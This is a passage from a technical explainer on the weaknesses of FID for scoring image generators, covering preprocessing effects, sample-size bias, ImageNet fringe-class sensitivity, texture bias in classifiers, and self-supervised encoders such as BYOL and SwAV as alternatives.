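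Torch-fidelity reproduces TensorFlow's resizing exactly, including its flaws, so that new scores match old ones. Parmar's group instead released Clean-FID, a library that resizes properly. Someone who wants to compare a generator with published scores needs the old procedure, but a team that rescores all the competing generators itself has little reason to keep the aliasing.

### Saving the images as JPEG

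JPEG compression stores colour at lower resolution and rounds away fine detail in blocks of 8×8 pixels. Parmar and colleagues took real FFHQ faces at 256×256 pixels and compared PNG copies, which lose nothing, with JPEG copies at quality 75, PIL's default. The two sets looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21, roughly seven times the score of a good face generator. The effect was weaker at higher resolutions, because shrinking the images afterwards removes some of the compression traces. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which any 8-bit image file requires, changed FID by less than 0.01.

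Saving generated images as JPEG makes the score worse when the real images are uncompressed, but it can improve the score when the real images are also JPEGs. The LSUN Churches dataset consists of photographs saved at JPEG quality 75. A StyleGAN2 generator trained on them had an FID of 4.00 when its output was saved as PNG, which improved to 3.48 when the output was saved as JPEG at quality 87. Compression slightly degraded every image, but it also added JPEG artifacts that the real photographs contain and the generator had only partly learned to imitate.

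One line of code can improve the score by 13%, which would be enough to claim an advance over an earlier method. This is a small example of the perceptual null space, the changes to a set of generated images that change the score without making the images look better or worse.

### How many images does the covariance need?

The features of n images can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, just as three points always lie in a plane. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix of pool3 therefore has at least one direction with no variation, even if the true distribution varies in all of them. Using slightly more than 2,048 images removes this problem, but the estimate is still very noisy. Even 5,000 images provide only about 10 million feature values to estimate the matrix's 2.1 million distinct entries.

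This noise raises the distance on average. Suppose that the generated features follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so the true distance is zero. The means of a finite sample will still miss the true means, some too high and some too low. The formula squares each miss, so they add up instead of cancelling. Something similar happens with the covariances. For D uncorrelated features that follow a bell curve with variance 1, and a reference known without error, the average estimate from N images is approximately

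D/N + D(D + 1)/(4N),

as long as N is much larger than D. The first part comes from the means and the second from the covariances. The second dominates because it grows with the square of the number of features. With 50,000 images, the result is about 21 for 2,048 features, 3.0 for 768, 0.19 for 192 and 0.02 for 64. Real Inception features are correlated and vary by different amounts, so these are not predictions for FID. But they show why people with few images turn to the lower taps, which need far less data to measure a much cruder set of properties.

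Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show the effect on the actual score by measuring the same two generators with different numbers of images:

| Real + generated images | Faces (FFHQ) | Cats (LSUN Cat) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| All + 50,000 | 5.14 | 7.83 |

Cutting both sets from 50,000 to 5,000 images more than doubles FID. Fixing the number at 50,000 doesn't solve the problem because the error differs between generators, as Bińkowski's simulation showed.

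Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain why FID measured with N images is approximately the true FID plus K/N. FID is a smooth function of averages over the generated images. With N images, the errors in these averages have a mean of zero and a mean square proportional to 1/N. Because the function curves upwards, positive and negative errors don't cancel, and they raise FID on average by an amount proportional to the mean squared error. The constant K depends on how varied the generator's features are and on how sharply the function curves at the true averages.

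When FID was plotted against 1/N for several GANs, where N is the sample size, the points for each GAN fell close to a straight line, but the slopes were very different. In a comparison of two trained GANs of identical design, which one had the better FID depended on N.

They correct for this by extending the line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an unlimited number of images. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets of at least 5,000 images, fit a straight line and read off its value at 1/N = 0. They can't check that value directly, but the same method accurately predicted FID for 100,000 images. Spreading the generator's random inputs evenly made the estimates more stable.

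In the figures from Kynkäänniemi's group, a line through the middle two rows of the table reaches an FID of about 4.5 for faces and 7.2 for cats at 1/N = 0, so FID at 50,000 images was too high by about 0.75 for faces and 1.0 for cats. Chong and Forsyth conclude that nobody should compare generators at a fixed number of images. That seems too strict when the scores are 5 and 15, but the bias is a serious concern when two generators differ by a few tenths of a point, as leading ones often do.

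Keeping more detail in the features makes reliable statistics harder to compute, and adding images does not remove this problem. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that feature spaces known to match human perception well have about 6 million dimensions, partly because they keep positions. A covariance matrix of that size would have about 18 trillion distinct entries. They doubt that 2,048 numbers can capture as much of what people see, but they also find it hard to imagine how anyone could compare distributions in such large spaces with a finite number of images.

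### VGG-16 and untrained networks

Precision and recall avoid part of this problem because they need only distances between vectors, not a covariance matrix. Kynkäänniemi's 2019 paper could therefore use VGG-16 as its encoder. Its similar results with Inception-v3 suggest that the network's design affects these two scores less than one might expect. The results provide little evidence about the effect of training, because both networks were trained to predict ImageNet labels.

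Papers compute precision and recall in different ways under the same names. *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* uses pool3 features, the three nearest neighbours and 50,000 training images. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* uses ADM's evaluation code, which supplies 10,000 stored real feature vectors. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside a ball around a real vector, and the ball's radius is the distance to that vector's third-nearest neighbour. This distance shrinks as real vectors are added, so the two papers' precision scores are not directly comparable. The encoder can also differ, since *torch-fidelity 0.4.0* (Obukhov, 2026) lists VGG-16, CLIP and DINOv2 alongside Inception-v3.

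A network with random weights is a more direct test of what training contributes. Its features still respond to colour, contrast and texture, but they can't be biased towards the ImageNet classes because the network wasn't trained on labels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list CLIP, SwAV and an untrained network as viable ways to check an improvement in FID, and cite a 2020 paper by Naeem and colleagues for the idea of using an untrained network.

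However, nothing about random weights makes the features emphasise what people notice, and untrained networks did poorly in the patch comparisons by Zhang's group. This suggests using random-weight features to check for ImageNet bias rather than as the main score.

### What a paper needs to state

Someone who wants to reproduce a score needs the following details:

| Setting | Example of a sufficient statement |
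|---|---|
| Weights | TensorFlow file of 5 December 2015, converted to PyTorch |
| Layer | pool3, averaged over positions |
| Dataset preparation | Shrunk from 1024 to 256 pixels with PIL bicubic, saved as PNG |
| Resizing for the encoder | TensorFlow's bilinear function, no antialiasing |
| Generated images | 50,000, saved as 8-bit PNG |
| Reference | Full training set, with the name of the statistics file |
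| Precision and recall | pool3, three nearest neighbours, 50,000 real images |
| Software | Name, version and numerical precision |

Numerical precision can also affect the score. Lightning AI describes the calculation as unstable and recommends 64-bit numbers instead of the default 32-bit ones.

A paper can specify most of these settings by naming a fixed evaluation program. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) follows ADM's protocol and uses its reference files. It also reports generating images in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic to save time, with no noticeable loss compared with full 32-bit. The evaluation program can't record a choice like that, or how a team prepared its training images, so the paper has to state them separately.

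## What do pool3 features respond to, and what do they miss?

Inception-v3 learned to separate the ImageNet classes, and its training didn't reward keeping information that doesn't help with that task. Pool3 features may hardly register a crooked eye if that detail never helps distinguish classes such as bow tie and seat belt. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied the consequences for datasets unlike ImageNet, such as portraits, and how far FID can fall without any visible improvement in the images.

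Their argument rests on the single affine step between pool3 and the logits, z = Wf + b, where f is the pool3 vector, W the table of weights and b the constants. The algebra alone doesn't prove that the features correspond almost directly to classes. With the 2015 weights file, the network computes 1,008 logits from 2,048 features, so the features could vary along at least 1,040 independent directions without changing any logit, and pool3 could store other information in those directions.

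The researchers therefore computed one Fréchet distance from pool3 features and another from the logits for snapshots of StyleGAN2 taken during training. The two distances were almost perfectly correlated, so the extra directions made little difference to the score. They caution that this may not hold for other kinds of generators or training.

### Which parts of a face affect FID?

FID compares large sets of images, so it has no value for a single picture. To find out which parts of a picture matter, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the feature statistics of 50,000 real and 49,999 generated images, then added one more generated image. Its features f change the generated mean from m′ to

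(49,999/50,000) · m′ + f/50,000,

and change the covariance in a similar way. With everything else fixed, FID becomes a function of that one image. The researchers differentiated it with respect to every value in the 2,048 maps that feed pool3, each of which has 8×8 positions. The importance of map k is the average squared derivative over its positions:

αₖ = (1/64) · Σ (∂FID/∂Aₖ(i, j))².

The heatmap's value at position (i, j) is the sum of αₖAₖ(i, j) over all maps, and the heatmap is then enlarged to the size of the image. Because pool3 averages each map, the derivative is the same at all 64 positions in a map. The heatmap therefore shows where the patterns that most affect FID occur in the image.

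For StyleGAN2's portraits, the highlighted regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, but the classifier must still divide its probabilities among ImageNet's classes, so it labels portraits as "bow tie", "seat belt" or "mortarboard". The highlighted region closely matched where the object named by the top label would be, although the method doesn't use the labels. Average sensitivity over 50,000 generated portraits was also higher outside the face than on it.

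The researchers call such poorly fitting classes *fringe classes*, and the features behind them *fringe features*. Cats gave better results, since ImageNet has several cat classes. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the cat, but also background objects such as washbasins.

As a check, the group split each image's pixels equally into important and unimportant regions and added random noise to one or the other. Noise in the important regions raised FID more, which supports the heatmaps. But the heatmaps cover only one generator at one stage. StyleGAN2 already generates faces well, so the features that respond to faces may already match those of real images, leaving little to correct. A generator that produced poor faces might give different heatmaps.

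### Lowering FID without changing the generator

If FID depends on fringe classes, selecting generated images to match the class mix of the real ones should lower it. The researchers labelled 50,000 real images with Inception-v3's top class and counted the images in each class. They then drew images from the generator, discarding any whose class was already full, until they had 50,000 with the same class counts as the real ones. FID fell by 8.4% to 11.3% on five datasets.

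Their second experiment optimised the selection directly, without changing the generator or any individual image. They generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each a weight, and computed the mean and covariance of the weighted set. They then adjusted the weights by gradient descent to reduce FID, typically over about 100,000 steps. Using the weights as probabilities, they drew 50,000 images from the candidates, allowing repeats.

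A real improvement should also show up in other feature spaces, so they measured the selected faces with three more encoders:

| Encoder | Random selection | Top classes matched | Weights optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

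The distance fell far more for the two ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, than for SwAV and CLIP. Random samples showed no clear improvement, even though a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at the images. The candidates with the largest and smallest weights included realistic and visibly flawed images in roughly equal proportions, so the optimisation had not simply thrown out bad pictures.

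Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that FID has a large perceptual null space and that most of the fall took place there. Changing the formula doesn't remove this space. The same selection lowered KID on faces by 87.5%, although the optimisation didn't target KID. A version of KID that compares all moments instead of the first three fell by 88.1%.

The researchers also tested how much of this comes from the top classes. They replaced each image's class probabilities with a list of its N most probable classes, and chose weights so that these lists matched between real and generated images. FID fell steeply even for small N and levelled off slightly above the value from the full optimisation. Matching N classes from the middle of each image's ranking lowered FID much less. The distance on CLIP features stayed almost constant throughout.

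Most of the gain doesn't carry over to other encoders, but this comparison can't rule out a small improvement in the images, which the researchers accept is possible. They also consider whether CLIP's distance might be less sensitive, so that a 1% fall would matter. Against this, they point to two face generators whose CLIP distances differ by about 40% and whose images visibly differ in quality.

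Part of the gap between encoders could also arise because the optimisation targeted Inception features, and a score usually falls most in the feature space where it was minimised. To measure this effect, the group would have needed to optimise the weights for CLIP or SwAV and then check the result with Inception-v3. However, the score also fell by 37% with ResNet-50, so much of the gain carries over to another ImageNet classifier.

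The selection may also have corrected a real mismatch between the generated and real portraits. If 3% of the real portraits include a bow tie but only 1% of the generated ones do, choosing more images with bow ties brings the generated set closer to the real one, even though no individual portrait looks better. FID combines image quality and the match between distributions in a single score, so whether this counts as an improvement depends on which of the two the score is supposed to measure.

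In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the top-class matching on faces with twelve encoders. The distance fell by 5.7% with Inception-v3, from 2.81 to 2.65, and by 3.8% with ResMLP, another kind of image classifier. It did not fall with SwAV or a version of CLIP, but it also did not fall with ConvNeXt or RepVGG, which are both ImageNet classifiers. It rose slightly with those two, from 78.03 to 78.19 for ConvNeXt and from 129.61 to 129.67 for RepVGG.

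So training on ImageNet labels is not enough to make an encoder vulnerable to this selection. One possible reason is that the selection matched Inception-v3's own labels. A portrait's top label is partly a coincidence, and another classifier may assign a different one. Selecting by ConvNeXt's labels might lower ConvNeXt's distance.

### A lower FID with worse faces

A generator's training can have a similar effect, though nobody selects images this way to publish a better score. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) changed the discriminator, the part of a GAN that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It receives features from a frozen, pretrained network instead of images. That network is usually EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. The method takes features from four of its layers, mixes them with fixed random weights, and trains a separate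 small discriminator on each of the four results.

Projected GANs reached the lowest FID yet reported on 22 datasets. They matched earlier records up to 40 times faster, cutting training from five days to under three hours on the same hardware. Sauer and colleagues avoided using an Inception network in the discriminator because its features would be strongly correlated with FID. They used EfficientNet instead, but it was trained on the same ImageNet classes.

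Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a Projected GAN with a FastGAN generator on faces and compared it with StyleGAN2. They chose versions with roughly equal FID and similar recall, so that neither had a clear advantage in variety. Random samples from Projected FastGAN contained many more distorted faces, and the distance on CLIP features also clearly favoured StyleGAN2. People in an earlier study by Sauer's group also found Projected FastGAN's faces lower in quality and less diverse, although its FID in that study was much better.

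The proposed explanation is that information about the ImageNet classes leaks to the generator through the discriminator. EfficientNet's features respond to seat belts and bow ties, so the generator learns to reproduce them in the right proportions, which improves its FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same could happen when ImageNet classifiers help choose training images or guide sampling.

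A result from Sauer and colleagues suggests that leakage does not fully explain the low scores. On photographs of churches, they compared two ResNet-50 networks in the discriminator, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other on images and captions using CLIP's method. The CLIP-trained network gave the lower FID, 3.80 compared with 4.40. If most of the benefit came from leaked ImageNet classes, the ImageNet-trained network should have scored better. The best EfficientNet reached 1.65, but ImageNet accuracy did not predict FID.

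Pretrained discriminators can also lower FID and make the images look better. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) took StyleGAN2-ADA generators, each trained on 1,000 images, and continued training them with pretrained networks in the discriminator, which improved FID. Fifty people per dataset then compared pairs of images from before and after this extra training and chose the more realistic one. They preferred the new version in 63.5% of comparisons for cats, 60.5% for churches and 53.8% for faces. The preference for faces was small but larger than the reported uncertainty of 1.3 points. A better FID from such a generator may therefore reflect better images, but FID alone can't show how much of the gain comes from them.

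### Do these features depend on texture more than shape?

A classifier may recognise an object differently from a person, even when the object belongs to an ImageNet class. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (Inception-v3 is a CNN, or convolutional neural network.) They made 1,280 images that combined the shape of an object from one class with the texture of an object from another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and four classifiers to choose among 16 categories.

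When people named one of the two correct categories, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, 31.2%. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9×9 pixels still included the right ImageNet class among its top five answers for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. Much of the ImageNet task can therefore be solved without putting an object's parts together, which helps explain why the networks chose the shape less often than people did.

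Changing the training images can make convolutional networks rely more on shape. ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 22% to 81% after Geirhos's group trained it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised the share to 62.2% with ordinary changes to the training images, including blur, noise, colour distortion and larger crops. Training on small random crops, the usual practice, increased the preference for texture, probably because a crop often cuts off part of the object's outline.

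The same study tested Inception-ResNet v2, a later relative of Inception-v3, which chose shape 23.1% of the time. It also checked whether ResNet-50 retains information about shape even when its final answer follows texture. A simple classifier using the last feature maps before average pooling identified the shape of 66.2% of the conflicting images and the texture of 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. Accuracy on shape was lower after pooling. Inception-v3 also averages its feature maps just before pool3, so it may lose some information about shape there too, though the study did not test that network.

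Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture in each image also carried colours and pieces of outline, and it took up more area because it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape.

Instead of putting two cues in conflict, Burgert's group weakened one at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

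| | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Shuffled in a 3×3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Shuffled in a 6×6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |

Breaking up medium-sized parts with the 6×6 grid hurt ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did. Smoothing should have hurt it most if it relied mainly on texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape. The test is imperfect, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds straight edges that the original photographs lack. Most of the images also came from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

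The two studies disagree about texture, but in both, older ImageNet classifiers depended more on small-scale detail than people did. ResNet-50 also kept 83% of its accuracy when images were cut into a 3×3 grid and the pieces were rearranged. If pool3 behaves similarly, a face with convincing skin and well-drawn but slightly misplaced eyes may barely worsen a generator's score. These studies didn't measure this directly with pool3, and its features clearly do respond to shape, because FID rose steadily when Heusel's group applied a whirlpool distortion to faces.

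### Splitting the distance by direction

FID gives a total without showing which differences between the images produced it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, divide that total among directions in feature space. They start from the best pairing of the two Gaussians, in which each real vector x has a generated partner T(x). For a direction w of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is

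FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))².

This counts only the part of each displacement that lies along w. By Pythagoras's theorem, the values for any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the full distance.

In the earlier example with a distance of 2, the generated images differed from the real ones only in the first feature, so all of the distance lies along that feature. Measured along the two diagonals, the same distance splits into 1 and 1. To concentrate the distance as much as possible, Lee and Kim choose the direction with the largest share, then the direction with the largest share among those perpendicular to it, and so on.

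A directional distance can be larger than the distance measured along that direction alone. In the earlier example of two features that differed only in their correlation, the total was about 0.42. Each feature contributed half of that, even though neither showed any difference by itself.

Lee and Kim applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They gave it the captions of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and compared its output with the photographs. The FID was 14.6. Of the 2,048 directions, the leading one accounted for 24.0% of the FID, the second for 3.8% and the third for 2.5%.

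The formula itself produces part of this concentration. The difference between two means is a single vector, so its whole contribution lies along one direction, however many features it involves. Here the leading direction was almost parallel to that vector, and the difference in means supplied 85% of that direction's share. The size of the share is therefore less informative than what the direction represents.

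To interpret the leading direction, the researchers wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP to find the 10% of COCO photographs that best fitted each description, then subtracted the mean Inception features of one group in each pair from those of the other to get a direction for each concept. A combination of a few of these concept directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the leading direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simplicity of composition had by far the largest weight in that combination. Stable Diffusion's images were shifted by 0.69 standard deviations towards simpler pictures with a single subject.

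The second direction mixed brightness, weather and whether the scene was indoors, and the generated images varied less along it than the photographs did. None of the 24 concepts explained the third direction, but it matched the rows of the table W for a group of ImageNet food classes, including Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito. This resembles the fringe classes in portraits, but the third direction accounted for only 2.5% of the distance.

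The leading direction also helps explain why FID can get worse when a diffusion model takes more steps, even though more steps produce each image more accurately. When Lee and Kim raised the number of steps from 15 to 50, the images scored better on ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer, but FID rose. Two thirds of the rise lay along the leading direction, because the images moved further towards simple compositions. The remaining third was the net effect of small increases and decreases along many other directions.

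The label "composition simplicity" only partly describes the leading direction. Measured on its own, the concept direction for composition simplicity accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of its rise, while the leading direction accounted for 24.0% and two thirds. The rest of what the leading direction captures has no clear name.

Changing the encoder didn't remove the effect. With features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network, the leading direction again corresponded to simple compositions and accounted for 14.0% of the distance. The concepts fitted this direction less well, with a similarity of 0.41, but the generated images were shifted along it by 2.2 standard deviations. This problem differs from the seat belts in portraits because a cluttered kitchen and a single cup on a table look different, and a distance from COCO should reflect that the generator produces too few cluttered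 kitchens. But the score is misleading when read as a measure of how good each picture looks.

Whether more steps raise or lower FID depends on the real images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran the same generator with eight different numbers of steps against six datasets, using captions or prompts suited to each. They also fitted straight lines to see how much of the variation in FID precision and recall could each account for:

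| Real images | FID with more steps | Explained by precision | Explained by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | Falls | 99% | 67% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Falls | 95% | 0% |
| MJHQ-30K (curated images) | Little change | 73% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Rises | 69% | 95% |
| Flickr30K (captioned photographs) | Rises | 31% | 85% |
| COCO | Rises | 68% | 83% |

For faces, FID followed precision, so it improved as individual images became more realistic. For the three most varied collections, it followed recall more closely and could get worse when images became more realistic but less varied. Each percentage was calculated from only eight points, and anything that changes steadily with the number of steps will fit well, so the differences between datasets matter more than the exact values. Lee and Pak also found that the effect of extra steps differed significantly between datasets when they used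 KID or DINOv2 features.

Lee and Kim found that extra steps shifted the average generated image in a similar direction for all six datasets. The shift brought generated images closer to the real ones for faces but took them further away for COCO. Both studies used a single generator and relied on ImageReward instead of human judges.

### When FID is still dependable

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They write that a high FID is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and that FID is highly dependable for following a training run as it converges. When tuning a generator's settings improves FID, the images also generally seem to get better, even if FID was already low. As support, they cite conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models, not a controlled test.

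During a single training run, the generator's design, the dataset and the discriminator stay the same, so the generator's tendency to reproduce fringe features may not change much between snapshots. Two generators with different designs or training methods may differ in that tendency, as Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 did, which makes a gap in FID between them harder to interpret.

Text-to-image generators are an exception to the advice about simple settings. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, raising either the number of sampling steps or the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, improved ImageReward and made FID worse. Tuning these settings for the lowest FID would therefore favor images with lower ImageReward scores.

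## What is the case for and against BYOL and other self-supervised encoders?

FID's sensitivity to seat belts and bow ties seems to come from the ImageNet labels, so an encoder trained without those labels might avoid it. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) is one such encoder. Its standard version turns an image into 2,048 averaged features, as Inception-v3 does, so it could replace Inception in the Fréchet formula with no other changes. But no published study seems to have scored image generators with BYOL features, so its suitability has to be partly inferred from its results on other tasks and from related encoders, mainly SwAV.

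### How BYOL trains an encoder

Many self-supervised methods train a network to use its features for one view of an image to predict its features for another view of the same image. The network can always predict correctly by giving every image the same vector, but the features are then useless, a failure known as collapse.

In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment that suggested a way to avoid collapse. They froze a network with random weights, which can't collapse because it never changes, and trained a second network to predict its outputs. They compared the two by linear evaluation, which means freezing an encoder, training a single affine layer on its features to predict the ImageNet class, and measuring the accuracy. The random network reached 1.4%, and the network trained to predict it reached 18.8%. BYOL makes this improvement continuous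 by slowly improving the target along with the network that predicts it.

A training step makes two views of one photograph, using different random settings. For each view, the program picks a random patch, resizes it to 224×224 pixels and may mirror it. It then changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, sometimes removes the colour, and applies blur and solarisation (which inverts the bright tones).

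The first view goes through the *online network*, which has three parts. The second goes through the *target network*, which has only the first two parts and uses older weights.

| Part | Input | Output | In the target network? | Kept after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (ResNet-50) | 224×224 image | 2,048 features | Yes | Yes |
| Projector | 2,048 features | 256 numbers | Yes | No |
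| Predictor | 256 numbers | 256 numbers | No | No |

The projector and the predictor are small networks with one middle layer of 4,096 numbers each. If p is the predictor's output for the first view and z′ the target projector's output for the second, the loss is

L = ‖p/‖p‖ − z′/‖z′‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos(p, z′).

The program divides each vector by its length, so the loss depends only on direction. The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are 60 degrees apart, 2 at a right angle and 4 if they point in opposite directions. The program then swaps the views, computes the loss again and adds the two values.

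Only the online network learns from this loss. The target network's weights ξ follow the online weights θ as a moving average:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

The rate τ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 by the end of training. At first, the target moves 0.4% of the way towards the online network at each step, so the influence of old weights halves about every 173 steps, but by the end the target hardly moves. Grill's group trained for 1,000 passes through ImageNet, with 4,096 images per step. Training took about eight hours on 512 of Google's TPU v3 cores.

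BYOL doesn't use labels or compare one photograph with another. After training, only the online encoder is kept, and its output is the natural choice of features for scoring a generator. As with pool3, each of the 2,048 numbers is the average of one of the network's last feature maps.

BYOL's loss has no term that explicitly prevents collapse, and removing either the predictor or the moving-average target network causes it. With both, a version trained for 300 passes over the data reached 72.5% accuracy in linear evaluation. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% without the separate target network, when guessing would give 0.1%.

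The group's hypothesis assumes that the predictor is always optimal. The loss (without the division by length) then equals the variance in the target's output that remains once the online output is known. Discarding information from the online output can never reduce that remaining variance, and a constant online output would leave all of the target's variance unexplained. BYOL never adjusts the target to reduce the loss, which would make the target's output constant. The hypothesis is supported by a test without a separate target network, in which BYOL with a faster-learning predictor did not collapse and reached 66.5%.

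### Other training signals

*SimCLR*, the source of most of BYOL's recipe for making the two views, prevents collapse with negative pairs. Training makes the two views of one photograph more similar to each other and less similar to the views of every other photograph in the batch. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, each view has 8,190 negatives. *MoCo* instead draws its negatives from a memory bank, and uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder to keep them consistent with each other. BYOL also uses such a copy, but to produce targets. Methods that use negative pairs, called contrastive methods, reward any feature that distinguishes photographs, whether or not a person would notice it.

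SwAV, introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), learns to sort images into clusters and is trained to put both views of a photograph in the same one. A linear classifier on its frozen ResNet-50 features came within 1.2 percentage points of a fully supervised network on ImageNet. The clusters are still categories of a kind, learned from ImageNet's photographs, although no person chose or named them.

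*DINO* is closer to BYOL. A student network learns to imitate a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of itself, on different views of the same image, but DINO doesn't use BYOL's extra predictor. *DINOv2* adds a second task, in which the student sees an image with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's features for those patches, so its features have to describe parts of a picture as well as the whole. DINOv2 was also trained on a much larger collection of photographs than ImageNet.

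*Masked autoencoders* (MAE) hide most of an image's patches and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels from the visible ones, instead of comparing views. The network needs information about the colour, sharpness and position of the surrounding content to fill a gap correctly, so this training does little to make it discard those details. Grill's group argues that learning from pixels takes a lot of computation and that so much detail may not be necessary for a good representation. That is reasonable if the goal is to recognise objects, but catching a generator's flaws may require the detail.

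### Does leaving out the labels remove the ImageNet bias?

The best evidence comes from SwAV. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated faces to lower FID, the Fréchet distance measured with SwAV features fell only about a third as much as the distance measured with features from a ResNet-50 classifier. SwAV normally uses the ResNet-50 design and trains on ImageNet photographs too, so its lack of labels is the most obvious reason for the difference. The distance fell even less with CLIP, which had not trained on ImageNet, so the choice of training images may explain some of the drop still seen with SwAV. However, both comparisons use only one generator and one dataset, and CLIP differs from SwAV in more than its training images.

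There is no comparable result for BYOL. It would probably behave more like SwAV than like the classifier, since BYOL and SwAV were trained on the same photographs without labels.

An encoder can also learn to separate ImageNet's classes without labels. In linear evaluation, a classifier using BYOL's features named the right class for 74.3% of photographs, compared with 76.5% for one supervised ResNet-50 and 78.9% for a stronger one. BYOL's features therefore contain much of the information that separates the 1,000 classes, but its training does not restrict them to it. Labels still had an indirect influence, because Grill and colleagues compared their design choices by ImageNet accuracy. Their tests would have counted against a design that was worse at naming dog breeds, even if it was better at judging images.

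The other main argument for self-supervised encoders is that their features transfer better to new kinds of images. Grill's group tested this by training linear classifiers on frozen ResNet-50 features for twelve other datasets:

| Dataset | Subject | BYOL | Supervised on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | Dishes | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 78.4 | 78.3 |
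| Birdsnap | Bird species | 57.2 | 53.7 |
| SUN397 | Scenes | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| Cars | Car models | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| VOC2007 | Everyday objects | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| DTD | Textures | 75.5 | 74.9 |
| Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Caltech-101 | Objects | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 96.1 | 94.7 |

BYOL did better on seven of the twelve datasets, but its average lead is only about half a point. On these numbers, the self-supervised features are about as general as the supervised ones. None of the datasets consists of portraits, the case where pool3's bias is best documented.

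BYOL's lead was clearer on tasks that require an answer for each pixel. When used to estimate the depth of indoor scenes, BYOL came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 84.6% of pixels, compared with 81.1% for the supervised encoder. In labelling each pixel with its object class, BYOL scored 76.3 and the supervised encoder 74.4. So BYOL seems to capture more about the layout of a scene. This might not benefit a Fréchet distance on averaged features, because pixel-level tasks depend on feature maps that still record positions, which averaging discards.

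### SwAV as a replacement for Inception-v3

Morozov, Voynov and Babenko (2021) argued in *On Self-Supervised Image Representations for GAN Evaluation* for replacing ImageNet classifiers with self-supervised encoders. They noted that most GAN papers still used the classifiers, despite long-standing objections to using them to judge images unlike ImageNet's. They recomputed FID, precision and recall with self-supervised features for recent GANs on the usual non-ImageNet benchmarks. They reported that these features gave a "more reasonable ranking of models", while the ranking from classifier features "often can be misleading". Their explanation is that features that work on many tasks and domains can serve as more universal descriptions of natural images.

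The score associated with the work of Morozov's group, often called SwAV-FID, is the Fréchet distance on the last averaged layer of a ResNet-50 trained with SwAV. In some cases it agreed with people's judgments of visual quality better than FID did. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, notes that the group also reported that FID often needed fewer images for a useful estimate when computed with self-supervised features, which would help with small datasets.

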